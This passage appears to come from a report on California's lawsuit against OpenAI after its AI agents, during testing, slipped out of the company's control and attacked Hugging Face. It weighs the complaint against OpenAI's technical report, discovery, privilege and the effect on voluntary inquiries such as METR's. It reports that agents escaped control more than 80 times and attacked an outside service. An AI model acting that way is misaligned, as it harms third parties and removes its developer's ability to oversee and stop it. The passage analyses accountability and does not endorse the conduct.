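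The complaint makes unproven allegations, and one of them does not match OpenAI's technical report. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The technical report says that OpenAI's own alert and the recovered credentials led it to contact Hugging Face, which then confirmed the connection. The two companies' messages from 17 to 20 July should show which version is right.

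The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. METR could not examine this wider pattern. In July the company had said it knew of no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. Both statements could be true if most of the 80 events were minor. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

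Litigation could therefore produce evidence that the voluntary inquiry lacked. The state can use discovery to obtain OpenAI's internal documents, question employees under oath and seek records from Hugging Face, Modal and other outsiders. The claims would determine which evidence is relevant, so the state could ask who saw the warning in May, why the tests continued after 27 June, and what OpenAI's managers knew about the models' earlier behaviour. The answers matter more for establishing OpenAI's responsibility than the agents' exact motive does.

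OpenAI can still object that a request is too broad, and a dispute over privilege is likely. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to disclose a forensic firm's report on a data breach. Lawyers had directed the firm's work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. That ruling does not bind a California state court, but the state could make the same argument about CrowdStrike's work.

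A lawsuit is also not designed to find a technical root cause. California could win by proving that OpenAI ignored obvious warnings, without showing which part of the training made the agents attack. The state's lawyers might not pay for retraining experiments they do not need, and the case could settle before anyone finds the cause.

The suit may also make voluntary inquiries harder to arrange. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages cases, but no equivalent rule covers a private report such as METR's. After the next incident, a developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to admit fewer outside investigators or to insist on more control over what those investigators publish. A public investigator with the power to demand evidence would not need the developer's agreement.
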